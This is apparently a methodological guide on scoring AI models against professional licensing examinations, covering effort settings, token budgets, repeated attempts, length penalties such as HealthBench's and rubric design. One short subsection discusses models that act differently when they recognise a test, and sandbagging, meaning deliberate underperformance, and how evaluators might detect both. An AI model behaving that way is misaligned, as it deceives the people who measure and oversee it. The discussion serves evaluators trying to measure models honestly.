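The largest model got four more questions right at high effort than at low effort, and the smallest got 15 more. Each configuration answered the questions only once, so the four-question difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-nano at its best scored more than nine points below GPT-5-mini at its lowest tested effort level, so high effort did not make up for the smaller model. The table probably understates the effect of the effort setting, because Antaki and colleagues dropped a fourth level, "minimal", after all three models did worst with it in a 26-question trial.

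More effort does not always help. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, high effort raised one model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered another's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared eight models on four sets of tasks for AI agents, and found that higher effort often solved more tasks in total but failed some that lower effort had solved. Neither study used examination papers, but their results are a good reason to try more than one level before assuming the highest is best.

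### Token budget

A token budget limits how much text, counted in word pieces, a model may read and produce. It is the nearest equivalent to a time limit, but there is no accepted way to convert minutes into tokens. Evaluators also tend to ask questions one at a time, each with its own budget, while a human candidate must divide the exam time among all of them.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested seven models under conditions closer to those of a human exam. They gave the models sets of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with a single budget for the whole set, and showed them how many points each question was worth. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and put less effort into later ones. With 20 questions, the five models that the team ran on its own computers did substantial work on only about 40% of them. Point values made almost no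 difference. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but still did not favour the questions worth the most.

A model with one computing budget for the whole exam might spend it on the early questions regardless of their value. This could matter a lot on an exam like the NextGen UBE, where a long answer is worth far more than a short one. Asking one question at a time avoids the problem and is usually sensible, but the evaluator should say that the model was not tested on dividing its effort among questions, a skill human candidates need.

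The most thorough study of larger budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) from the AI Security Institute. It tested six models, ranging from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks and reused results from two cybersecurity tests. These are research benchmarks, not licensing papers. The closest to a professional examination is HealthBench, which marks answers to health conversations against rubrics written by physicians.

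Each model could keep revising and resubmitting its answer until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. In one condition, it learned only that its answer had been saved, while in the other it learned whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, its score. The table compares the budget that other evaluators typically use with the larger one in this study, using the top of the range where typical budgets vary.

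| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Health conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
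| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks had little left to gain, perhaps because their typical budgets were already large. HealthBench's result is more surprising, since its budget grew more than 600-fold. The lack of tools cannot fully explain it, because Humanity's Last Exam also had no tools and still gained almost 12 points.

Part of the explanation may be that the models ran out of new things to write. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model started repeating itself, before it had used up its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may also have lacked the medical knowledge, which extra thinking would not supply, that the model grader may have been unable to recognise further improvement, or that this way of running the models may have suited the task badly. They did not test which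 explanation is right.

A modest computing budget may be enough for short written answers in law and medicine, as it was for HealthBench, but this is a guess until someone runs the same comparison on an examination. The bar examination's performance tasks could well benefit more from a larger budget.

### Tools and web access

Professional examinations allow some aids and forbid others. CFA candidates may bring an approved calculator, and the performance tasks on the bar examination come with their own legal sources. A model tested under candidates' conditions should get the same documents and perhaps a calculator, but no web search.

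Search changes what the examination measures. In the medical search study described earlier, most of one system's gain from search presumably came from looking up medical information, which doctors also do at work but not during a licensing examination. An evaluator interested in performance at work has good reason to allow search. The International Network recommends turning off internet access wherever the task does not need it.

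Some chat products search the web or run code without being asked, so evaluators need to check whether the product did either before treating a result as closed-book. Using the model through an API with tools switched off is safer.

### Attempts and who picks the answer

Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of passing one sitting of an examination. If it sits three times and the evaluator counts the best result, the chance of at least one pass is:

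1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, or 87.5%

If a model has a chance p of passing on each of k independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 20% chance of passing each attempt would pass at least once about 49% of the time with three attempts and 89% with ten. Human candidates can resit too, but they wait for another sitting and face a new paper.

The effect is even larger if the evaluator picks the best attempt separately for each question. A model that gets any given question right 60% of the time would usually fail an exam like CFA Level I, where Patel and colleagues required 70% overall, but it could pass if scored on its best attempt at each question.

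| What counts as a right answer | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 60% |
| Right on at least two of three attempts | 65% |
| Right on any of three attempts | 94% |
| Right on all three attempts | 22% |

The model passes comfortably under the third rule, with 94%, and fails under the others. But applying the third rule requires the answer key, so nobody could use it on a real client's problem. The last row is more relevant to a client who needs the same question answered correctly every time.

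These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that all questions are equally hard. In practice, a model tends to fail the same questions repeatedly, so extra attempts help less. In their HealthBench tests, McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored at least about the median. The average success rate with one long run was 50.1%. At that rate, ten independent runs would have produced at least one success 99.9% of the time. When the team divided the same budget among ten runs and counted the best, the rate was 78.4%, so changing the scoring rule still raised it by 28 percentage points.

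Resubmitting within a single run had a similar effect. On HealthBench, it raised the success rate by 14.2 points, with most of the gain coming in the first three submissions. Without feedback, the gain was still 12.7 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. McFadyen and colleagues counted the highest-scoring submission, which the model itself had not identified as its best. When they counted the first or last submission instead, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

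A human candidate hands in one script, so the fair equivalent is the one answer that the model submits. The model may draft and revise any number of times within its computing budget. For a test of best performance, a second model can choose among several answers, provided it does not see the answer key or rubric.

Feedback makes repeated attempts useless on multiple-choice questions. If each question has three options and a model learns after each attempt whether its answer was correct, it will answer every question correctly by the third attempt. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

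Reporting the average of several runs is safer than reporting the best one, even when the differences between runs look small. Patel and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.5 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro's step-by-step constructed responses. If scores from independent runs were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the best of three would be expected to score about 3 points above the average (0.85 × 3.5) by chance alone.

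### A procedure for controlling the settings

Trying ten prompts on the examination and reporting only the best result amounts to taking the best of ten attempts. Evaluators can avoid this by tuning prompts and settings on separate questions, then recording their final choices before running the actual examination. The International Network suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. It adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentages.

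That split works badly for examinations. A quarter of an 88-question CFA paper is 22 questions, so each would be worth 4.5 percentage points, and the sample might not follow the official topic weights. The pass mark also becomes hard to use, since the examining body set it for a whole paper. It is better to tune on another year's paper or a different company's mock exam and keep the entire examination for the final run.

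Every model should get the same amount of tuning. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults was enough to change a leaderboard, although it studied models that represent text as numbers for search and similar tasks. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that tuning the prompt for each model also changed rankings among chat models. An evaluator can set the same limit for each model, such as ten prompt variants on the same 50 tuning questions, and also report scores from one shared prompt. The evaluator should report any difference in ranking between the two.

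The model must not be given the rubric. Someone who writes both the rubric and the prompt can easily reveal part of the rubric through an instruction such as "mention the limitation period", which gives away a mark. Patel and colleagues showed their rubric only to the grader. The model may be given anything printed on a human candidate's paper, including the points for each question. Scores returned between submissions also reveal something about the rubric, so a model tested under a candidate's conditions should not receive them.

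Evaluators should record refusals and cut-off answers separately from wrong answers. If a model answers 100 questions, 5 answers hit the token limit and score zero, and 90% of the rest are right, its score is 85.5%. Readers can't tell from that score that a low limit caused about a third of the lost marks. If a fixed budget is part of the test, the zeros should stand. Otherwise, the cut-off is a fault in the set-up, and the evaluator should raise the limit and rerun the question for every model. A refusal should normally stand too, since a client would get the same refusal, but an evaluator testing best performance may reasonably try another prompt. Evaluators should set these rules before they see the marks.

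It also helps to record the model version, the provider that ran it, the settings and the full answers. The International Network points out that the same model can have materially different capabilities when run by different providers, and that its answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero.

Finally, the evaluator should run the paper at several budgets and plot the score against the budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. The budgets might be 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens per question. The plot shows whether a low score reflects the model or the limit, and it lets readers compare two models at the same budget. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget with:

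growth per tenfold increase = (score at largest budget − score at half that budget) / log₁₀ 2

One definition of weak growth is a gain of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in the token budget. If a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly with 32,000 tokens and 172 with 64,000, it gains 1 percentage point from a doubling. That is equivalent to about 3.3 points per tenfold increase (1 / log₁₀ 2), so the score is still rising by this definition. But the difference is only two questions, so the evaluator would need several runs at each budget to tell whether the gain is real.

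### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and an examination paper looks like one. The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign of this in the model's reasoning, and warns that it may occur without such signs. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave one small model the same tasks in test-like and everyday wording. The test-like wording made its reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, but did little to improve accuracy. An evaluator can make a similar check by rewriting some questions as requests from a client and having examiners confirm that the task is unchanged.

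A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then understate its ability, and more tokens or better prompts might not fix this. If a model fails easy questions but answers harder ones on the same topic, evaluators have a reason to investigate. Patchy knowledge can produce the same pattern, however, so an examination score alone cannot show whether the model is sandbagging.

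## Controlling the length and style of answers

Human candidates write under a time limit, so they have to choose what to leave out. A candidate who spends 30 minutes of a one-hour task writing, at 30 words a minute, produces about 900 words. A model doesn't face this time pressure, and many marking schemes reward it for writing more.

Suppose a rubric gives one mark for each expected point and deducts nothing for anything else. If each extra suggestion has a 10% chance of matching a point the answer would otherwise have missed, a candidate who adds twenty suggestions gains two marks on average without knowing any more law or medicine.

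Some long answers deserve their marks, though. If a client asks whether it is too late to sue over a contract, an answer that gives the time limit and explains an exception that fits her facts is better than one that gives only the time limit. A paragraph that retells her facts or repeats the conclusion is padding. A list of eight exceptions, seven of them irrelevant, is harder to judge because it includes the right one but leaves the client to find it.

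Style can mislead examiners too. Nagl cites research in which human graders gave higher marks to longer scripts, legible handwriting and legal jargon. A model could benefit from this bias because its text is always legible and it can easily use jargon. When style is part of the task, as in a letter to a worried patient, the rubric should explicitly give marks for it.

### Ways to control length

| Control | Advantage | What it distorts |
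|---|---|---|
| Length limit in the prompt | Closest to a human candidate's conditions | A tight limit can force out useful content |
| Cutting off the excess | Simple and exact | Hurts answers that put the conclusion last |
| Negative points for wrong or irrelevant statements | Discourages guessing directly | Discourages reasonable suggestions too, and examiners may disagree about relevance |
| Fixed penalty on the score | Cheap and easy to check | Treats useful additions and padding alike |
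| Statistical adjustment fitted to the scripts | Suits the particular examination | Can remove credit for completeness |

A length limit in the prompt is probably the best starting point for comparing models with human candidates. The evaluator can base the limit on real exam scripts, for example by choosing a length that 90% of candidates stayed under, and give every model the same instruction.

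Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tried limiting the length of answers from a medical system developed by their employer, TietAI. They told the system to aim for 2,000–3,000 characters and to cut wordiness without dropping doses, thresholds or warning signs. They tested the change on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's set of 525 conversations with clinicians, which a model grades against rubrics. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7, a change smaller than the standard error of either score.

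Cruz and Rey-Blanco say that the score already includes a penalty for length. The shorter answers would have reduced the penalty by about 4.7 points, so the score before the penalty must have fallen by about 3.6 points. The limit apparently removed some content that the rubrics rewarded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the score fell from 67.7 to 65.9 in the results table, although according to a footnote it rose. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also tuned their target length partly on the same 525 cases they used for the test.

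Cutting answers off at a length limit is hard to justify unless the candidate knew about the limit. Legal answers often state the issue and the rule, apply the rule to the facts and then conclude, so a cut can remove the conclusion from a sound answer but not from a worse one that began with its conclusion.

Negative points change whether a guess is worth making. If a correct statement gains g marks, a wrong one loses c marks, and the candidate has a probability p of being right, adding the statement pays only when:

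p > c / (g + c)

If a rubric gives two marks for a correct statement and deducts one for a wrong one, a candidate gains on average from any guess with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Padding that contains no errors still loses no marks unless the rubric also deducts marks for irrelevance.

A statistical adjustment estimates how many marks come with extra length and subtracts them, but the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose answers earning six marks average 400 words and answers earning three average 200, because six good points take longer to write than three. A line fitted to those answers gives 1.5 marks per 100 words. If the evaluator uses it to adjust every answer to 300 words, both groups average 4.5 marks, and the better candidates lose all the credit for their extra points. Having the same candidate answer the same questions at different lengths is a safer way to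 estimate the effect.

### The HealthBench Professional penalty

OpenAI estimates its penalty roughly in that way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, which make a model write more or less, and calculated an adjustment that is linear in the length of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rule for HealthBench Professional is:

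adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

An answer of 2,000 characters, or about 330 English words, keeps its raw score. An answer of 3,500 characters is 1,500 over, so at 1.47 points per 500 characters it loses 4.41 points. An answer of 1,000 characters gains 2.94 points. Only the final answer counts toward the length, so the model can reason for as long as its settings allow.

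OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives raw and adjusted HealthBench scores in a table, with the average answer length in characters. The penalty for each extra 500 characters is 2.99 points on the original HealthBench, 3.92 on its Hard version and 0.20 on its Consensus version. Models already score about 95 on the Consensus version, so longer answers probably can't raise the score much.

| Model | Professional: raw → adjusted | Length | Original HealthBench: raw → adjusted | Length |
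|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 → 46.2 | 3,616 | 63.1 → 57.7 | 2,904 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 → 39.6 | 4,863 | 64.2 → 50.9 | 4,222 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 → 45.9 | 3,400 | 60.7 → 56.8 | 2,645 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 → 48.1 | 3,308 | 55.7 → 54.0 | 2,275 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 → 51.8 | 3,818 | 58.4 → 56.5 | 2,313 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 → 60.5 | 3,228 | 55.6 → 57.0 | 1,764 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 → 57.7 | 3,618 | 58.7 → 57.0 | 2,285 |
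| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 → 55.7 | 3,389 | 55.4 → 55.8 | 1,930 |

On HealthBench Professional, the length adjustment lowers every score but leaves the ranking unchanged. On the original HealthBench, it moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest flagship, from seventh to joint second. A reader who saw only the raw scores would think that OpenAI's models had got worse at answering health questions. Publishing both raw and adjusted scores, with the average answer length, prevents this and shows how much the results depend on the penalty.

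The penalty removes the average benefit of writing more, whether that benefit came from padding or useful detail. It therefore takes too many points from a model whose extra sentences are unusually useful and too few from one that pads. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers can be better when they add valuable information.

Moving the 2,000-character starting point raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking, though it can change which models reach a fixed pass mark. Taken literally, the bonus for short answers would give a blank answer 5.88 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.68 on HealthBench Hard. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a similar adjustment in which any answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero, however short it is. An evaluator could also keep blank answers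 and refusals at zero.

The straight line may also fail for very long answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, compares two ways of training a medical model with rubrics. In one, a grader marked each criterion separately and the marks were combined; in the other, the grader gave the whole answer a single score. Separate marking led to final answers about twice as long, even though the rubrics included negative points for errors.

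On HealthBench Hard, separate marking produced a higher raw score (56.2 against 50.5) but a lower adjusted score (3.8 against 31.9). It gained 5.7 raw points but lost about 34 more points to the length penalty. At OpenAI's rate, the penalty implies answers averaging roughly 8,700 characters, more than twice the longest average OpenAI lists for that benchmark. The benefit of extra length probably levels off well before that point, while the penalty keeps growing. The low adjusted score is good evidence that the answers were too long, but it is a poor estimate of the model's medical knowledge.

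An evaluator who borrows one examination's length penalty for another also needs to check its size. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on medical material and raised its HealthBench score from 39.4 to 49.3. After a length adjustment, the scores were 35.7 and 40.3, so more than half of the gain disappeared. But they used the 1.47-point rate from HealthBench Professional, and OpenAI's rate for the original HealthBench is 2.99. At that rate, the trained model would score about a point below the untrained one. Neither rate is clearly right, because OpenAI estimated both from its own models, and the grader here was Gemma-4-31B, a Google model.

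The evidence-traceable benchmark instead estimated its own rate by varying the length of answers to its questions. This rate was equivalent to about 2.9 points per 500 characters, roughly twice that of HealthBench Professional. The benchmark set the starting point at the median length of the models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for one type of question.

The order of the calculation can also affect the final score. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports adjusting the score of each HealthBench Professional answer for length, averaging the adjusted scores, and then limiting the average to the permitted range. If an evaluator instead sets negative scores to zero before averaging, with no upper limit on each score, short answers keep their full bonus while poor long answers avoid part of their penalty.

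### Whether graders favour long answers

Nagl's review cites evidence that models used as graders favour long answers, including when they choose the better of two. Length may also explain part of some models' improvement on CFA questions when they were prompted to show their reasoning.

The best evidence against a length bias comes from Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 written questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers, in most cases against a rubric. Although longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, the models' average scores did not follow length. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 520 characters per answer and averaged 87.5%, while GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 230 and averaged 86.8%. Luna's score also rose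 from 79.0% to 93.4% with more reasoning effort, though its answers stayed about the same length.

According to Lin, a longer answer to a given question often covers more of the rubric, and the graders rewarded that coverage. This is plausible, but the comparison is between two different models. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the graders gave a small bonus for length, the averages could still be equal. No human examiner marked the answers, so there is no independent measure of their quality. The study also provides little evidence about essays, since all six sets received nearly the same marks.

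Human preferences don't always depend heavily on length. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite MedArena, a platform where clinicians choose between two models' answers. Its rankings remained stable after adjustment for length and formatting.

Lin's result is compatible with OpenAI's penalty. A grader with no bias toward long answers will still score them higher if they satisfy more criteria and the rubric deducts little for their other content. OpenAI's rate combines this effect with any bias in the grader. To measure the bias alone, an evaluator has to change an answer's length while keeping its substance the same.

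### A padding and restyling test

The evaluator can take a sample of answers from across the range of marks, including any human scripts, and prepare four versions of each.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | None, to show how much marks vary on a second marking |
| Padded | Half as long again, with repeated facts, restated conclusions and general remarks |
| Shortened | About a third shorter, with every substantive point kept |
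| Restyled | Same points and similar length, but with headings and lists turned into paragraphs, or technical terms into plain words |

A model can rewrite the answers, but a qualified person should confirm that each version makes the same points as the original. This matters most for the shortened version, because cutting a phrase that looks unnecessary may remove a condition or a dose. Padding in the longer version should not include invented cases or studies, because a grader would be right to deduct marks for them.

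Graders should then mark all the versions, mixed in with other scripts, under the normal rules. No human examiner should see two versions of the same answer, and a model grader should mark each version in a fresh session. For each answer, the shift is the mark for the altered version minus the mark for the unchanged copy.

Suppose that 60 answers, each marked out of 24, gain an average of 1.1 marks from padding, and that the individual shifts have a standard deviation of 2 marks. The 95% interval is:

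1.1 ± 1.96 × 2 / √60 = 1.1 ± 0.5 marks

Padding therefore adds between 0.6 and 1.6 marks, or 2.5–6.7% of the total, which could turn a fail into a pass. If the average padding was 150 words, that is about 0.7 marks per 100 words. Detecting smaller effects takes larger samples, and narrowing the interval to one percentage point either way would take about 270 answers.

If padding raises marks, the evaluator should first correct the instructions to graders and repeat the test. If padding still raises marks, the measured rate is a better basis for an adjustment than OpenAI's, because it comes from the same questions and graders and does not reduce credit for useful content. If shortening lowers marks but padding does not raise them, the shortening may have removed something important, and an examiner should read the affected pairs side by side.

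The evaluator should report the change in marks after restyling separately for human and model scripts. A grader who rewards polished prose may give a hurried human answer several more marks after restyling but give a model's answer no more, because it was already polished. In that case, part of the model's lead over human candidates comes from its style.

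## Writing the rubric

Suppose a question asks whether a tenant can recover her deposit. An examiner could mark the answers for accuracy and clarity, which suit almost any law question, or use a task-specific rubric, written for this question alone, that lists the rule on deposits, the deadline for claiming and the dates that matter. Nagl describes the choices in writing such a rubric for a law examination, and evaluators in medicine and finance face most of the same ones.

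### What earns the marks

A rubric can give marks for the right result, for spotting the issue or for the reasoning. Nagl recommends giving marks for the reasoning, because marking only the result rewards guessing and penalises a candidate who defends a different answer well.

If a rubric gives all six marks for the conclusion "the tenant can recover the deposit", a candidate who guesses yes or no gets three marks on average. If it instead gives two marks for stating the rule, three for applying it to the dates and one for the conclusion, the same guess gets half a mark on average. The second rubric also lets a candidate keep most of her marks if she reaches the opposite conclusion through a defensible reading of the dates.

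Giving marks for merely naming an issue rewards the long lists discussed earlier. A criterion such as "explains why the deadline had not passed" is harder to satisfy with a list.

The result still matters when a client would act on it, as with a drug dose or a bond price. In such cases, the rubric can give separate marks for the method and the number. It should also specify how many marks a correct conclusion gets without its legal basis, which the Thai bar's marking rules did not cover.

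Criteria should give credit for good answers that the rubric's writer did not think of. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research reports on everyday and professional questions, makes a criterion optional if it depends on a particular example that the question does not ask for. In a law exam, "supports the rule with a relevant authority" is usually a better criterion than one that names a single case.

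### Yes-or-no criteria or levels

Graders agree more often when they judge each criterion as met or not met than when they can also choose "partly met". *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared model graders with people on long research reports and found agreement about 20 points higher with two labels than with three. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also found higher agreement with two labels for all three of its model graders, using 3,695 judgements that people had reviewed.

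Part of this advantage comes automatically from merging labels. *DRBench Pro* used the same verdicts for both comparisons and, for the two-label version, counted everything short of "satisfied" as not covered. Graders who agreed when there were three labels still agree after the merger, and some who disagreed now agree, so the raw percentage agreement cannot fall. The merger also discards information, because a candidate who knows the deadline but counts it from the wrong day gets the same zero as one who never mentions it.

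Splitting the criterion is often better. "States the deadline correctly" and "counts it from the right day" can each have a yes-or-no answer, and a candidate who meets only one gets half the marks. *XpertBench* (2026), a set of professional tasks from ByteDance, requires every criterion to cover a single requirement that the answer either meets or does not. When an examiner splits a four-mark criterion in two, each part should get two marks, or the topic will count for more than before. However, Nagl reports that ever smaller criteria do not always improve agreement, and suggests a few yes-or-no requirements for each step of the expected answer.

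Levels are more useful for qualities that are hard to split into yes-or-no checks, such as how persuasive a memo is. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) combines yes-or-no checks written for each task with five broader criteria that experts score from 0 to 3. An evaluator who uses levels should describe each one in writing and attach a sample answer, since one examiner may give a 2 to work that another would give a 3.

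A grader needs labels besides "met" and "not met", even for a yes-or-no criterion. Nagl separates "not met" from "not applicable", "uncertain" and a failure of the check itself, because only "not met" is a fault in the answer.

### Weights and negative points

Most rubrics give important criteria more points. Sharma and colleagues used weights from −5 to +5 and treated criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 as mandatory. *XpertBench* uses weights from 1 to 10 and also labels each criterion essential, important or optional.

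An answer can miss the most heavily weighted criterion and still score well. If one criterion is worth 10 points and ten others are worth 5 each, an answer that misses only the first scores 50 out of 60, or 83%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria for each case, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a minimum number of them. An answer can still reach that minimum without meeting the most important criterion.

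Evaluators also need to justify the weight they give each point. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set its weights without clearly explaining why one point matters more than another. If the examining body publishes the marks for each part, evaluators should use them. Otherwise, two examiners can set weights separately and discuss any large differences before they see the scripts.

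Some German marking schemes reserve points for overall impression. Nagl argues against letting examiners distribute these points freely, since nobody can check how they did so. Points tied to named criteria are easier to defend, and one German proposal gives 15–25% of the marks to structure, legal method and language. Nagl also allows a small overall component, perhaps a tenth of the marks, if the examiner writes down why the answer earned it.

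HealthBench is the best-known rubric with negative points. Its formula is:

score = points earned / total positive points available

"Points earned" includes deductions. A negative criterion describes an error, so an answer that "meets" it loses points. Suppose a question has four criteria, worth +5, +5, +3 and −4, and an answer meets one of the +5 criteria, the +3 and the −4:

- Points earned: 5 + 3 − 4 = 4
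- Positive points available: 5 + 5 + 3 = 13
- Score: 4 / 13 = 31%

Without the error, the answer would have scored 8/13, or 62%. An answer that met only the negative criterion would score −4/13, or −31%. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, individual scores can be negative, and only the average over all conversations is limited to between 0 and 1.

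Under this formula, the effect of an error on the score depends on how many good things the rubric's author happened to list. The 4-point error lowers the score by 31 percentage points here, but it would lower it by only 8 in a rubric with 50 positive points. An evaluator who wants an error to have the same effect on every question can set each deduction as a share of the question's total marks.

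### Who writes the criteria, and who checks them

HealthBench, ProfBench and XpertBench all rely on experts, but in different ways. The tasks in *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) require the kind of multi-page report that a professional might request from a junior colleague.

| | HealthBench | ProfBench | XpertBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 health conversations | 80 reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting | 1,346 tasks in fields including law, finance and healthcare |
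| First draft | Physicians | The specialist who set the task, without using a language model | A language model, working from an expert's reference answer |
| Criteria per task | Median of 11 | About 15 to 60 | Mostly 15 to 40 |
| Weights | −10 to +10 | A rating of importance | 1 to 10, plus a label |
| Review | Physicians' verdicts on 34 shared criteria | A reviewer approves each criterion or sends it back | A second expert reviews every criterion, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of tasks |

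HealthBench's 48,562 criteria came from 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across conversations and cover important behaviour on which physicians agreed strongly. Physicians judged 29,511 model responses against the consensus criteria, and others can use the resulting 60,896 verdicts to check a model grader.

That check leaves out most of the rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were specific to one conversation. Good agreement on the shared criteria is therefore only indirect evidence about the rest. Physicians also disagree about the shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) left 81.8% of the variation unexplained after accounting for the physician and the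 criterion. No physician judged the same case twice, so the study could not separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency in each physician's own judgments.

ProfBench's specialists had to justify each criterion in writing, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Two more specialists then repeated the yes-or-no marking for 1,127 pairs of answers and criteria. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.912.

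The high kappa shows that the criteria are easy to apply, but they could miss much of what makes a report good. One sample criterion from a finance task requires the report to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. Wang and colleagues classify it as a test of reasoning, but a report could satisfy it by including that sentence without any argument.

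*XpertBench* saves time by starting from rubrics drafted by a model. Sharma and colleagues avoided such drafts because reviewers may anchor on a draft and miss what it omits. Nagl adds that a reference answer does not show which steps deserve points, what a candidate can manage under exam conditions or which alternative solutions are equally good. In the studies Nagl reviews, generated rubrics were worse than expert ones. A model may also favour its own style when it drafts or applies a rubric. *XpertBench* shows no obvious sign of this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of the 14 models tested despite helping to draft the rubrics and grading the answers.

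*XpertBench* also dropped tasks without clearly definable success criteria. This makes marking more consistent but probably removes some of the work that depends most on professional judgement.

Having experts write rubrics is expensive. Each ProfBench task took 10 to 20 hours, including setting the question and marking three answers. At that rate, six long essay questions would take 60 to 120 hours. If money is short, it is reasonable to have a model draft the rubric, as long as the examiner first writes down the main points of a good answer independently and then reviews every criterion.

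*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well models combine the findings of clinical studies, describes a sensible procedure for reviewing its rubric. Physicians mark each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". If several physicians review the same rubric, they work independently and then settle their differences in writing before the rubric is frozen. This review was still under way when the first results appeared.

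The evaluator should freeze the rubric before anyone marks the test scripts. Otherwise, someone who likes a model's answer may add a criterion that the answer meets. Trying the draft on a few separate scripts before freezing it will expose many ambiguities. If a fault appears later, Nagl recommends issuing a new version, recording the change and regrading every script on the affected criteria.

### Alternative solutions, follow-on errors and grave errors

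Adding up points works well when every good answer takes the same approach, but less well when a candidate takes a different one, carries an early mistake forward or makes one very serious error. German examination law has explicit rules for the first two cases, and Nagl uses them to show what a rubric needs.

**A defensible alternative.** Under German law, examiners may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently with weighty reasons. They may still give it fewer marks if the argument is weak. In Nagl's example, step A carries 4 points and step B carries 6, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. For instance, A might be whether there is a contract, and B what damages the buyer can claim under it. A candidate who defensibly argues that there is no contract has no reason to discuss damages.

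If the examiner marks this script out of 10, it can score at most 4, or 40%, even though the candidate did nothing wrong. Marking it out of 4 gives 100% for much less work. If step B is labelled "not applicable", the examiner still has to choose between the two totals.

The examiner can instead write a separate list of criteria for the "no contract" route, also worth 10 points. It might give 6 points for a fuller argument about whether a contract exists and 4 for claims that do not depend on a contract, such as recovering money already paid. The two lists should require comparable work, although the answers need not be the same length. Another option is to ask every candidate to discuss damages in case a court finds there was a contract. German exams sometimes require this. It works well for questions written for the study, but adding it to an official paper would change the examination.

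Examiners can't foresee every route to an answer, so when a script takes an unexpected one, the grader should pass it to a qualified person instead of marking it against the closest list of expected steps. The record should also show why a step is missing, since a candidate who didn't need to address damages and one who forgot to may both have written nothing about them.

A rubric can penalize a candidate twice for the same mistake. Suppose a finance question asks for the value today of $110 due in a year. The correct discount rate is 10%, which gives $100. A candidate who wrongly chooses 8% and then discounts correctly gets $101.85. If the rubric gives 4 points for the rate and 6 for the answer "$100", the candidate loses all 10 points for one mistake. If the second criterion is instead "discounts correctly at the candidate's own rate", the candidate keeps the 6. The candidate should still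 lose points for a new arithmetic error in the second step.

German law likewise forbids examiners to penalise the same error again in later steps that depend on it, though they decide how much weight a follow-on error has. The contract example is harder because a candidate who wrongly decides that there is no contract may stop there. Full marks for damages would then reward work the candidate did not do, but no marks would penalise the first error heavily. The examiner has to choose a rule in advance, and can avoid the problem by asking every candidate to discuss damages.

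A model might also write that there is no contract and later assume that there is one, without addressing the contradiction. This differs from openly arguing the second point in the alternative, and the grader should not pick whichever version scores best. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative routes or follow-on errors, so examiners should read these scripts themselves.

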